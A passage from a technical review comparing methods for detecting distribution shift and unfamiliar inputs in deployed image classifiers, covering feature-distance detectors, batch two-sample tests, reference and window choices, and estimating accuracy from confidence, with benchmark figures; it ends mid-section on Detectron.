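A monitor that relies on a single signal of this kind is vulnerable to deliberate attack. Gursoy and Mansard warn in *TriScore* (2026) that an adversarial shift can change the model's decisions without changing that signal.

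### Results on a recent benchmark

ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched its validation set for images that annotators had mistakenly given a label when they belonged to none of the classes. They found 655, including a photograph of a fish called a Denison barb that was labeled "electric ray". They then tested 21 detectors on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

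With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images, the best combination detected 35.6% of the foreign ones. With ResNet-50, the best detector caught 19.8%. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance came first on six of the eight networks, but by a small margin.

The same detectors do far better on other benchmarks. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight networks, using the best detector for each entry. This slightly overstates the performance an operator could expect, because the operator would not know in advance which detector was best.

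| Foreign images | Detected at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 98.8% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 83.1% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 81.2% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35.0% | 0.842 |

Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that the older sets take their foreign images from other sources, so a detector may respond to a difference in photographic style. The new images were collected the same way as the familiar ones. They are also hard, since a human annotator had already mislabeled every one, and more than half show a class closely related to the one in their original label. A deployed classifier would probably receive a mixture of easy and hard cases.

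Detectors can do worse on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Even choosing the best distance-based detector in each setting gave an average AUROC of only 0.553.

### Why the features fail

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not fix this, because a feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. Their simplest example is the network from the previous section, which was 95% accurate on its own three classes but whose features for dogs and cats overlapped.

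To measure how much of the error on larger problems comes from indistinguishable features, they used four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and three sets of foreign images. For each combination of network and image set, they trained the linear classifier mentioned earlier, which they call an oracle because it learns from labelled foreign images as well as familiar ones. They treat its AUROC on new examples as the best any detector could achieve with those features, and attribute the remaining error to indistinguishable features. For example, if the oracle has an AUROC of 0.90, they attribute an error of 0.10 to this cause.

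The second part comes from irrelevant features. A network may have a few feature directions that separate familiar from foreign images, and hundreds that do not. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all of them, so noise in the irrelevant directions can hide differences in the useful ones. Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the foreign images to choose a smaller set of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components) before calculating the distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed almost the whole gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

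The useful directions depend on the foreign data. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on texture photographs and iNaturalist. An engineer therefore cannot select the directions before release without knowing what kind of foreign images the network will receive.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight models that match images to text. Using only the names of the 1,000 familiar classes, the best detector for each model caught 22% of the foreign images on average. Adding the correct names of the foreign classes raised the average to 86%, while adding plausible foreign names generated by a language model raised it only to 41%. The models' features already contained most of the necessary information, but the detector needed the correct names to compare the images with.

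### Why uncertainty fails

If an unfamiliar input's features are indistinguishable from those of familiar inputs, its output scores will be too, because the network computes its logits from those features. Output scores also mix uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity of the input. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse might fit several ImageNet classes, so a good classifier should be unsure of the label even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues used output scores to distinguish such multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

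A small network trained on cars and trucks made the opposite mistake, classifying dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. Across 14 networks and three sets of foreign images, flagging images by their maximum probability missed an average of 66.5% of the foreign images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. Adding a feature score to an output score helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. Adding a class for "anything else" worked when the foreign images resembled those used to train it. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of this class flagged bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled its familiar class of porcupines. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a large set of foreign images improved most detection results, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered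 or differently collected images of familiar classes. This loss of accuracy is a serious drawback for drift monitoring, because a classifier should keep working when the lighting changes.

### Modelling the inputs instead

An alternative is to train a separate model of the inputs that assigns each image a probability density p(x), and to treat images with a low density as foreign. This form of input-based monitoring does not depend on what information the classifier has discarded.

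Li and colleagues object that a low density is not the same as a high probability of being foreign. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are proportional to

p(x | foreign) / p(x)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign values one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although foreign values are much more common around 2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A terrible model, with its mean placed far below zero, simply ranks larger values as more suspicious and has an AUROC of 0.92.

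Density also depends on details that the user may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and a model learns the frequency of each breed, any given dog will look 100 times as unusual as any given cat, which doesn't help detect an animal that is neither, such as a horse.

The argument from the two normal distributions is limited, because the terrible model does better only because someone knew which side the foreign values were on. It would fail completely if they were on the other side. No fixed score, including one based on internal signals, can be best against every possible foreign distribution.

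Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows, models that calculate a density directly, on photographs of celebrities. Flows that fitted these photographs better were not consistently better at detecting other kinds of photograph. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well using its reconstruction error, but failed on textures. It could often reconstruct a noisy picture of a texture accurately despite never having trained on one, so the error was often too low to flag the image. These results concern the densities of single images, so two-sample tests, which compare whole batches, need separate evidence.

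### What defenders can reply

A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly what we want to know. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, detectors on a strong modern network caught 83% of the foreign images in NINCO, a considerable improvement on having no monitor. Li and colleagues themselves agree that extensive pre-training on many classes generally helps, because the network learns features that its final task does not require.

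Pre-training has limits. Even the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD. Earlier exposure may also explain some good results. The ImageNet-OOD images were probably not entirely new to EVA02-L, which had trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection they come from.

A better reply concerns irrelevant features. Nobody can choose the useful directions before release, but foreign images do arrive afterwards, and a detector can learn from them without labels. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, do this with a method called DART:

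1. Use the maximum probability to divide the first batch of images into probably familiar and probably foreign.
2. Average the features of each group. The line between the two averages is an estimate of the direction that separates them.
3. Score each image in the next batch as 1 − a/(a + b), where a is its distance from the familiar average and b its distance from the foreign one. An image with a = 3 and b = 1 scores 0.25 and is probably foreign.
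4. Divide the batch by these scores, update both averages and continue.

DART averaged an AUROC of 0.96 over five sets of foreign images with ImageNet as the familiar data, while the best of 19 other detectors reached 0.91. This is good evidence that part of the error Li and colleagues found disappears when a detector can adapt to the data in use.

The test conditions were favourable, though. Half of the images in every batch were foreign, and the foreign images usually came from a single source. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five sources, the AUROC fell to 0.68. They report that the method still works when only 1% of images are foreign, if a special starting procedure stabilises it first. DART also cannot separate two kinds of image, such as dogs and cats, if their features overlap in every direction.

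### The best layer depends on the corruption

Most of these detectors use the penultimate layer, but drift does not affect all layers equally. Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at the highest severity to both familiar and foreign images, and measured how well each layer still separated the two groups. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Gaussian noise reduced the separation mainly in the late layers and defocus blur mainly in the early ones.

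DART averages its scores over several layers because an operator rarely knows in advance which corruption will occur. Versions that used a single layer occasionally did better, as the third block of layers did under Gaussian noise, but they failed badly under other corruptions. The combined version performed best on average and never failed as badly.

In an experiment with box monitors, Henzinger and colleagues trained a digit network on only a few of the ten classes. Monitoring three layers together detected more of the remaining digits than monitoring any single layer. When the network was trained on many of the classes, monitoring the last hidden layer was enough. Monitoring more layers also increases the total number of warnings, because an image raises a warning if it falls outside the box in any layer.

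The Mahalanobis distance, a score that depends on clean training data, performs poorly on corrupted images even when it combines several layers. On uncorrupted ImageNet images, its AUROC was 0.81 with one layer and 0.87 with several. Under corruption, these figures fell to 0.26 and 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked corrupted familiar images as more foreign than corrupted foreign ones. The AUROC of the maximum probability fell only from 0.87 to 0.73. The detector that tends to do best on clean benchmarks may therefore be a poor choice when the whole environment is drifting, for instance when fog covers both known and unknown objects in front of a car.

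### A fragile result

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to use several layers. The method treats the activations at five points in a ResNet-50 as signals, breaks them down by frequency and scale, and trains a second network on the result to predict whether the classifier is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 50.5% for the classifier's maximum probability.

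The average comes from three training runs that differed only in their random seed, with AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. The second monitor was no better than guessing. The standard deviation is 25.3 points, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 16% to well above 100%, so the three runs do not establish that the method beats chance on average.

Other details add to the doubt. The paper's central claim is that the frequency content of activations changes more between layers when the classifier is wrong, but the difference was only 1.9%. Given the spread, that difference alone corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54. Removing the frequency analysis from the monitor raised its AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8%, though this comparison used a single seed and the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The maximum probability did no better than chance,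 which is also surprising because classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong. Arunan J acknowledges that the training is brittle and suggests combining several monitors, which would at least make one failed run less damaging.

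## Experiments comparing internal and input-based tests on batches

A score that barely separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones can still reveal a shift when a monitor averages it over a batch. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.54 means that their averages are about 0.14 standard deviations apart. With two batches of 1,000 images, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, so a shift of this size would be detectable if it affected the whole batch. The monitor's designer still has to choose whether to compare the inputs themselves, the network's outputs, or values from inside the network.

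### The 2019 benchmark

The historical reference point is the 2019 benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues. It uses tiny images and old networks, but later papers still borrow its design, which has three steps:

1. Compress each image into a short list of numbers.
2. Run a two-sample test on the compressed source and target images.
3. If the test handles only one number at a time, run it on each number with a Bonferroni correction.

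The internal signal was the ten class probabilities from a ResNet-18 classifier, which the researchers compared class by class with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This is a version of black box shift detection, a method derived only for label shift. The simplest input-based alternative tested every pixel value instead. An image has 784 of these in MNIST and 3,072 in CIFAR-10, so a single pixel needed a p-value below about 0.00006 in MNIST or 0.00002 in CIFAR-10 to raise an alarm, compared with 0.005 for a class probability.

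Rabanser and colleagues also tried a domain classifier, a second network that learns to tell source images from target images. They trained it on half of the images and used a binomial test to check whether it beat guessing on the other half. They also reduced each image to 32 numbers using the compressing part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. They tested both a trained autoencoder and an untrained one with random weights.

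The ten simulated shifts were Gaussian noise at three strengths; combined rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths; adversarial changes (small changes computed to mislead the classifier); the removal of images from one class; and two mixtures of image changes with class changes. The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the batches contained 10 to 10,000 target images. The table gives the share of shifts detected on MNIST and CIFAR-10 together.

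| Quantity tested | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Classifier's predicted class only | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Trained domain classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The probabilities performed best at every sample size. They did much better than the predicted classes alone, probably because many shifts change the classifier's confidence before they change its answer. For example, if the probability of the right digit falls from 0.99 to 0.8, the predicted class stays the same. The domain classifier did badly on small batches, where it had few examples to learn from.

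These averages depend heavily on the mix of shifts. The test on the probabilities needed only 20 images to detect every case in which the batch contained only zeros, some of them distorted. It missed the faintest noise in 90% of runs even with 10,000 images. It detected the removal of one class in 7% of runs with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The rate for a single shift comes from only 30 runs, so a difference of ten percentage points between two such rates could easily be due to chance.

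### The maximum mean discrepancy

The same benchmark gives a different ranking if one test handles all the numbers at once. For this, Rabanser and colleagues used the MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Identical examples have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. The width σ is the median distance between the examples. With x for reference examples and y for new ones, the estimate is

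MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where the first two averages leave out the comparison of an example with itself. If both batches come from the same distribution, examples are as similar across the batches as within them, and the estimate is close to zero.

Suppose the reference batch is (0, 1) and the new batch is (2, 4). The median distance is 2, so σ = 2. The similarity is 0.61 within the reference batch, 0.14 within the new batch and 0.19 on average between the two. MMD² is therefore 0.61 + 0.14 − 0.38 = 0.37. A permutation test gets a p-value by pooling the examples, splitting them again at random and recalculating the estimate. Four numbers can form two pairs in only three ways, which give 0.37, 0.16 and −0.53. The observed value is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. Batches of realistic size can be split in far more ways, so their p-values can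 be much smaller.

With 1,000 images, this test detected 50% of the shifts using the classifier's probabilities, 55% using raw pixels and 61% using the untrained autoencoder. With 100 images, it detected more shifts using the probabilities (35%) than using raw pixels (28%), but the most using the untrained autoencoder (43%).

The probabilities may do worse here because the kernel depends on the distance between values, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only their order. If drift lowers a typical top probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the order changes and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect it. But the two lists of probabilities are only about 0.01 apart, so the kernel value is almost the same as for identical lists.

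The fairest comparison lets each signal use its best test. An autoencoder counts as input-based monitoring here because it is separate from the deployed network. The internal signal leads the best input-based method by 0.47 to 0.43 with 100 images, 0.70 to 0.61 with 1,000, and 0.79 to 0.77 with 10,000. The last comparison excludes the kernel test, which Rabanser and colleagues ran only up to 1,000 images because its computation grows with the square of the batch size. The internal signal's lead in this benchmark is at most about half as large as the comparison with raw pixels suggests. The main practical advantage of the internal signal is that the classifier already exists, so nobody has to build or maintain a second network.

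### A partial reproduction

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) at the e-commerce company Trendyol reran part of the benchmark, covering the pixel-by-pixel test, a test on random projections of the pixels, and the MMD on raw pixels. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average and by at most 0.14. They did not rerun the test on classifier probabilities, so their results support only the input-based half of the comparison.

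Their breakdown by type of shift helps explain the classifier's advantage. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of the three input-based tests detected more than 7% of the adversarial shifts. The test on probabilities detected 83% across both datasets in the original study, which implies at least two-thirds on CIFAR-10 alone. This is expected because an adversarial change barely alters the pixels but is designed to alter the output.

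The results are less favourable to the classifier when the shift removes a class. Its outputs had no clear advantage over raw pixels, although a label shift should be the easiest case for them. In the reproduction, MMD on raw pixels detected 60% of these shifts on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, an average close to the 40% that the original study reported for classifier probabilities.

### Distances inside the network

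If outputs beat pixels because the network has compressed the image usefully, a layer just before the output might do better still, since it has discarded less. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2023), in *MAGDiff*, tested this with what they call an activation graph. Let h_i be the activation of unit i as it enters a layer, and W_ji the weight that connects it to unit j in that layer. The graph records the product W_ji·h_i for every connection. For each class, the researchers averaged the graphs of up to 1,000 training images, then measured how far a new image's graph lay from each average. With m_i for the class average of h_i, the squared distance simplifies to

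d² = Σ_i (h_i − m_i)² · Σ_j W_ji²

The graph-based statistic is therefore a weighted distance between activations, in which units with larger outgoing weights count more. In the paper's small example, one unit has outgoing weights of −1, 2 and 3, whose squares sum to 14. Another has weights of 0, 4 and −2, whose squares sum to 20. If an image produces activations of (1, −2) and the class average is (2, −1), each activation differs from the average by 1, so d² = 14 + 20 = 34 and d is about 5.8. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this measure does not account for correlations between units.

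A network with ten classes gives ten distances per image, the same as the number of class probabilities. Arnal and colleagues could therefore compare the two signals using the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the same correction. They used five image datasets, six strengths each of noise, blur and geometric distortion, and 1,500 random draws for each setting. On average, tests on the distances detected 40.7% of shifts with 100 images, and tests on the probabilities detected 24.7%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 80.4% and 59.2%.

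The researchers chose strengths that made the weakest shifts nearly undetectable and the strongest easy to detect, so the averages are useful only for comparing the two signals. Some results with 100 images at the fourth of the six strengths show how much the gap varies. Half of the images were shifted for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all were shifted for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and shift | Activation distances | Output probabilities |
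|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 93.3% | 17.6% |
| MNIST, blur | 63.1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| Imagenette, noise | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Imagenette, blur | 29.3% | 4.5% |

The MNIST results probably exaggerate the difference between the two tests. Under weak blur, the test on probabilities raised an alarm in at most about 0.1% of runs, even with 1,000 images. A test with an actual false-alarm rate of 5% would raise an alarm in about 5% of runs with no shift at all, so this one was much stricter than necessary. A better-calibrated threshold might detect some of the shifts it missed. On CIFAR-10, the two tests were closer in strictness, and the test on distances still detected shifts much more often.

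The distances did not always do better than the probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, distances at the last layer detected 44.9% of shifts on average, compared with 46.2% for the probabilities. Distances measured two layers further from the output detected 53.7%. The distances brought no improvement for label shift, as Arnal and colleagues had expected, because the output already summarises the network's information about the class. Testing the distances and probabilities together was also disappointing, probably because doubling the number of tests makes the threshold for each one stricter.

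Greater power is sometimes a drawback. Blur hardly affected the MNIST network's accuracy, so many of the extra detections in the table would have led an engineer to investigate a harmless change.

Arnal and colleagues compared their method only with output probabilities, so their results don't show that features from the deployed network work better than features from a separate one. The mammography tests by Roschewitz and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do, because representations from networks other than the classifier also revealed most scanner changes. A hospital that already runs a general-purpose image network could probably use that network's representations to detect a new scanner, but would need to check separately for shifts that affect only the classifier.

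### Histograms of every hidden unit

Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, monitored individual units throughout the network. For each unit, they took 500 activations from validation images and 500 from test images, sorted both into the same 30 bins, and calculated

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the validation counts served as the expected ones. A result above 49.6 counted as a failure. They repeated this for 20 subsets per unit and recorded the share of units that passed more than half of their tests.

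In three small networks, between 60% and 77% of units passed on ordinary MNIST test images. On inverted images, with black and white swapped, fewer than 1% passed, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 5% and 11%. The pass rate and accuracy also fell together as more noise was added to the images.

A threshold of 49.6 should let 99% of tests pass when nothing has changed, so the pass rate on ordinary images is suspiciously low. The formula is probably the cause. It treats the expected counts as exact, but they come from a sample of 500 and are as noisy as the observed ones. With all 30 bins well filled, the statistic would average about 58 without any drift, which is above the threshold. Dividing by the sum of the two counts instead of the expected count would correct this. Some of the failures may also reflect a real difference between MNIST's training and test images, which Rabanser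 and colleagues found.

The experiment shows that large shifts are detectable in many hidden units. Ayers and colleagues did not run the same tests on outputs or pixels, so it remains unclear whether those units are needed to detect the shifts. Inversion, for example, turns a mostly black picture into a mostly white one, which average brightness would reveal. Their method also has to store activations from the whole network, a storage requirement they acknowledge could become prohibitive for large models.

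### Gradients of the last layer

A backward pass provides another internal signal. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, monitored the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the weights of the last layer. A digital twin is a model that engineers keep in step with a physical system, in this case to control it. For a network that predicts a single number ŷ and is trained on half the squared error, the gradient for the weight on activation h_i is

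(ŷ − y) · h_i

so it combines the error with the activation that contributed to it. This can reveal changes that the size of the error does not. Suppose h_i is always 1 or −1 and the error is also 1 or −1, at random. The gradient then averages zero. If drift makes the error match the sign of h_i every time, the errors are no larger than before, but the gradient now averages 1.

Chen and colleagues smoothed the gradients over time, then used a version of the Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations to measure how far the smoothed values lay from their usual average. In a simulated system whose behaviour changed at step 200, this method raised an alarm at step 207.

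The detector's problems began after the first alarm, when the network had been retrained on recent data and the detector had to learn a new baseline. The researchers ran 30 simulations for each retraining method and found that the detector's reliability depended on the method. When they retrained only the last layer, the detector later raised false alarms in 23 runs. When they retrained the whole network, it missed the next change in 9 runs. It worked best with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raising false alarms in 3 runs and missing no changes.

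Chen and colleagues did not compare this method with one based on output probabilities. The comparison would also be uneven, because the gradient requires the true outcome y, which a control system observes moments later but a hospital may not learn for months. Using y lets the method detect pure concept shift. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) avoids the need for labels when predicting vehicle movements. Its model uses the first half of an already observed path to forecast the second half, so the true answer is always available. However, it scores one path at a time, so its results do not carry over directly to tests on batches.

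### Choosing the reference batch

All of these tests compare new data with a reference, and the choice of reference can determine the result. Training images are a poor reference for internal signals because the network was fitted to them. It may be more confident about them than about new images of the same kind, and a sensitive test would flag that difference as drift. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used validation images as the reference, and Chen and colleagues also used held-out data.

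Held-out data can differ from new data too. When Rabanser and colleagues applied their tests to the standard MNIST training and test sets, with no simulated shift, the tests still detected a shift. The cause was that the digit 6 leans slightly further to the right in the training set. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not harm the classifier, but a monitor using this reference data would have raised an alarm as soon as it was deployed.

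In an experiment at Trendyol, several tests were useless because of how the researchers sampled the reference. Pullu and colleagues added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million rows and compared 50 consecutive blocks with a fixed reference. The column-by-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm for every block, with or without drift, because some columns contained identifiers. The researchers had taken the first rows of each block rather than a random sample, so the identifiers never matched. A faster approximation of the MMD, with its threshold set from blocks before the drift, detected 80.4% of the blocks with strong drift and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the others. That false-alarm rate is somewhat too low because it includes some of the blocks used to set the threshold. The test was unreliable when the drift altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

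A monitor must also either keep its reference fixed or move it forward in time. Suppose a score rises by 0.07 standard deviations a week and each week brings 500 images. Comparing each week with the one before gives a difference of about 1.1 times the standard error, which will rarely raise an alarm however long the drift continues. Comparing week ten with a fixed reference of 500 images from the start gives a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, or 11 times the standard error. A moving reference suits an engineer who wants to detect sudden faults and accepts slow change, but a fixed one is safer for a network whose weights have not changed since release.

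### Choosing the window length

The number of recent images in each test, called the window, involves a similar choice. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual drift. For example, suppose the reference is very large and a fault raises a score by 0.5 standard deviations for 100 images. In a window of exactly those images, the average rises by five times the chance error. In a window of 2,500 images that includes them, the average rises by only 0.02 standard deviations, which equals the chance error. The larger window is better for detecting a small permanent rise of 0.05 standard deviations, which is 2.5 times the chance error with 2,500 images but only half the chance error with 100.

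Long windows also delay the alarm, by about one window in *What Changed?* (2026). The paper's test for changes in the correct labels also had to wait for those labels, so holding them back by 1,000 samples delayed detection by exactly 1,000 samples. Its label-free test for changes in the inputs was unaffected. Running a short and a long window together covers both kinds of drift, but the second set of tests is another source of false alarms.

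### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that these choices are a symptom of a deeper problem. Engineers want to compare the process that generated the data at two moments, but a detector compares two windows, each covering a period of time. In their example, the average of a stream rises steadily from 0 to 10. Cutting the stream in half, as many detectors do, gives two windows whose averages are only 5 apart. With a later cut, the second window describes the latest data better, but the first describes the earliest data worse. Outside simulations, nobody knows when the process changed or can check whether an alarm was right. They conclude that drift detection is ill-posed.

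The argument is strong against a detector that must find both its reference and the moment of change in the same stream. It is weaker for a deployed network, because the developers know which data they used to measure its accuracy before release. Whether this month's images differ from those data is a well-defined question, and a two-sample test with a fixed reference addresses it directly. The recent window may still mix older and newer conditions, which can delay an alarm. The verification problem is serious for field records, but less so for controlled experiments.

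Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested 22 methods on 11 data streams, such as electricity prices and weather records, and ranked them by accuracy. Random forests (collections of decision trees) that were retrained on a schedule, without a drift detector, had median ranks of 3 and 4. The best method, a forest that uses detectors to replace its weaker trees, had a median rank of 2. The choice of classifier mattered more than the presence of a detector. The researchers ask what purpose a detector serves if retraining on all past data works so well.

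Detectors look more useful in their table when the classifier stays the same. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, had a median rank of 17 with no resets, 12 with scheduled resets, and 9 with resets triggered by the best detector. For a single decision tree, the ranks were 13, 13 and 9. Picking the best detector afterwards favors detectors, and ADWIN, another popular one, reached a rank of only 16 with naive Bayes. Gower-Winter and colleagues also point out that better accuracy doesn't prove that the alarms coincided with real drift, because a detector that triggers often also retrains the model often. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that detectors add nothing.

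The experiment included no neural networks, and every method eventually received the correct label for every example at no cost. Scheduled retraining is an obvious choice under those conditions. But a hospital that pays radiologists for each label must decide when to buy more, and the experiment did not measure how well an alarm helps with that decision. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that drift detection is not pointless. They want detectors to describe where and how the data changed, which would also help an engineer choose a correction.

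## Experiments on telling harmful drift from harmless drift

An engineer choosing a correction also needs to know whether the drift has lowered accuracy. A statistically significant test result doesn't show that it has, because even trivial differences become significant in large enough batches. When Pullu and colleagues added noise to a tenth of the images in a batch, the median p-value of the pixel-by-pixel test fell below 0.05 only with 10,000 images, whereas 50 were enough when every image had noise.

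Many shifts do little harm. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) generated 7,273 shifts from four datasets on house prices, bicycle rental, credit and health. They removed most of one group, such as houses above the median age, from a model's training data and then brought that group back. A statistical test that used the true labels found a rise in the average error in only 17% of these shifts, although the researchers had designed them to expose a weakness. It found a rise in the share of unusually large errors in 41%, so the proportion of harmful shifts depends on the definition of harm.

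Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should warn only when a chosen measure of error has risen significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harmful shift similarly. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate the error from labels for the new data, but a monitor without labels has to infer it.

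### Similar drift at two hospitals

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a network that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. They compared reference images from three hospitals that used the same scanner with images from two hospitals that each used a different scanner. The MMD was about 25 times its normal level at both of these two hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times its normal level at the first and 270 times at the second. Yet the network's AUROC for tumours fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second.

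Guan and Zhou describe these distances as measures of input shift, but they apparently calculated them from the network's own image representations. If so, a hidden-layer signal did not distinguish the harmful shift from the harmless one.

The output probabilities did separate the two hospitals. For a tumour probability p, the researchers measured confidence as 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0.6 for a probability of 0.8 and 0.06 for 0.47. Average confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the second. They repeated the comparison on 20 batches per hospital, but each hospital's batches all came from the same scanner, so the results are closer to two independent observations than to 40.

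### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A fall in confidence doesn't show how many answers are wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, convert confidence into an accuracy estimate with a method called average thresholded confidence. It chooses a threshold t on labelled source data so that

share of source images with confidence below t = error rate on source images

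and then uses the same threshold on the target data:

estimated target error rate = share of target images with confidence below t

Suppose a classifier gives ten labelled source images confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55, and misclassifies two of them. A threshold of 0.65 puts two images below it, matching the number of errors, though these need not be the two misclassified images. After release, ten new images have confidences of 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68, 0.63, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.52. Four are below 0.65, so the estimated error rate is 40%. Using the average confidence as the estimated accuracy would give an error rate of 27%.

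Overconfidence does not distort the estimate if it is the same before and after release. If the network's confidence were 0.95 where it should be 0.65, the threshold would be 0.95 instead. The method fails when new images make the network overconfident in a way that the old ones did not. Suppose the confidences after release were 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.60, and five of the ten answers were wrong. Only one image would be below the 0.65 threshold, so the estimated error rate would fall from 20% to 10% when the actual rate had risen to 50%.

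Garg and colleagues tested the method on many shifts, using entropy to measure confidence. They first applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to bring confidence closer to accuracy on source data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. In the middle column, accuracy is estimated from the rate at which two separately trained copies of the network disagree.

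| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The last row covers cases where a class has different members after deployment than in training, such as new breeds of dog. On another dataset with this kind of change, the gap was 18.3 points even for thresholded confidence, which is too large for anyone to tell a minor problem from a serious one.

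Garg and colleagues also prove that no estimator works for every kind of shift. For example, the earlier pneumonia classifier had an error rate of 15% on balanced classes, and its pneumonia predictions then fell from 55% to 34% of images. Under label shift, this means pneumonia has fallen to 20% of cases. The classifier still misclassifies 10% of pneumonia cases and 20% of the others, so its error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. If each prediction is instead as reliable as before, which can happen under covariate shift, 18.2% of pneumonia predictions and 11.1% of the others are wrong, and the error rate is 0.34 × 18.2% + 0.66 × 11.1% = 13.5%. The change in predictions is therefore consistent with either a higher or a lower error rate.

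### Training classifiers to disagree

Another approach looks for other classifiers that do equally well on the source data but give different answers on the target data. If many exist, the training data did not settle the right answers for the new images, and the deployed classifier may be wrong. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turn this idea into a test called Detectron:

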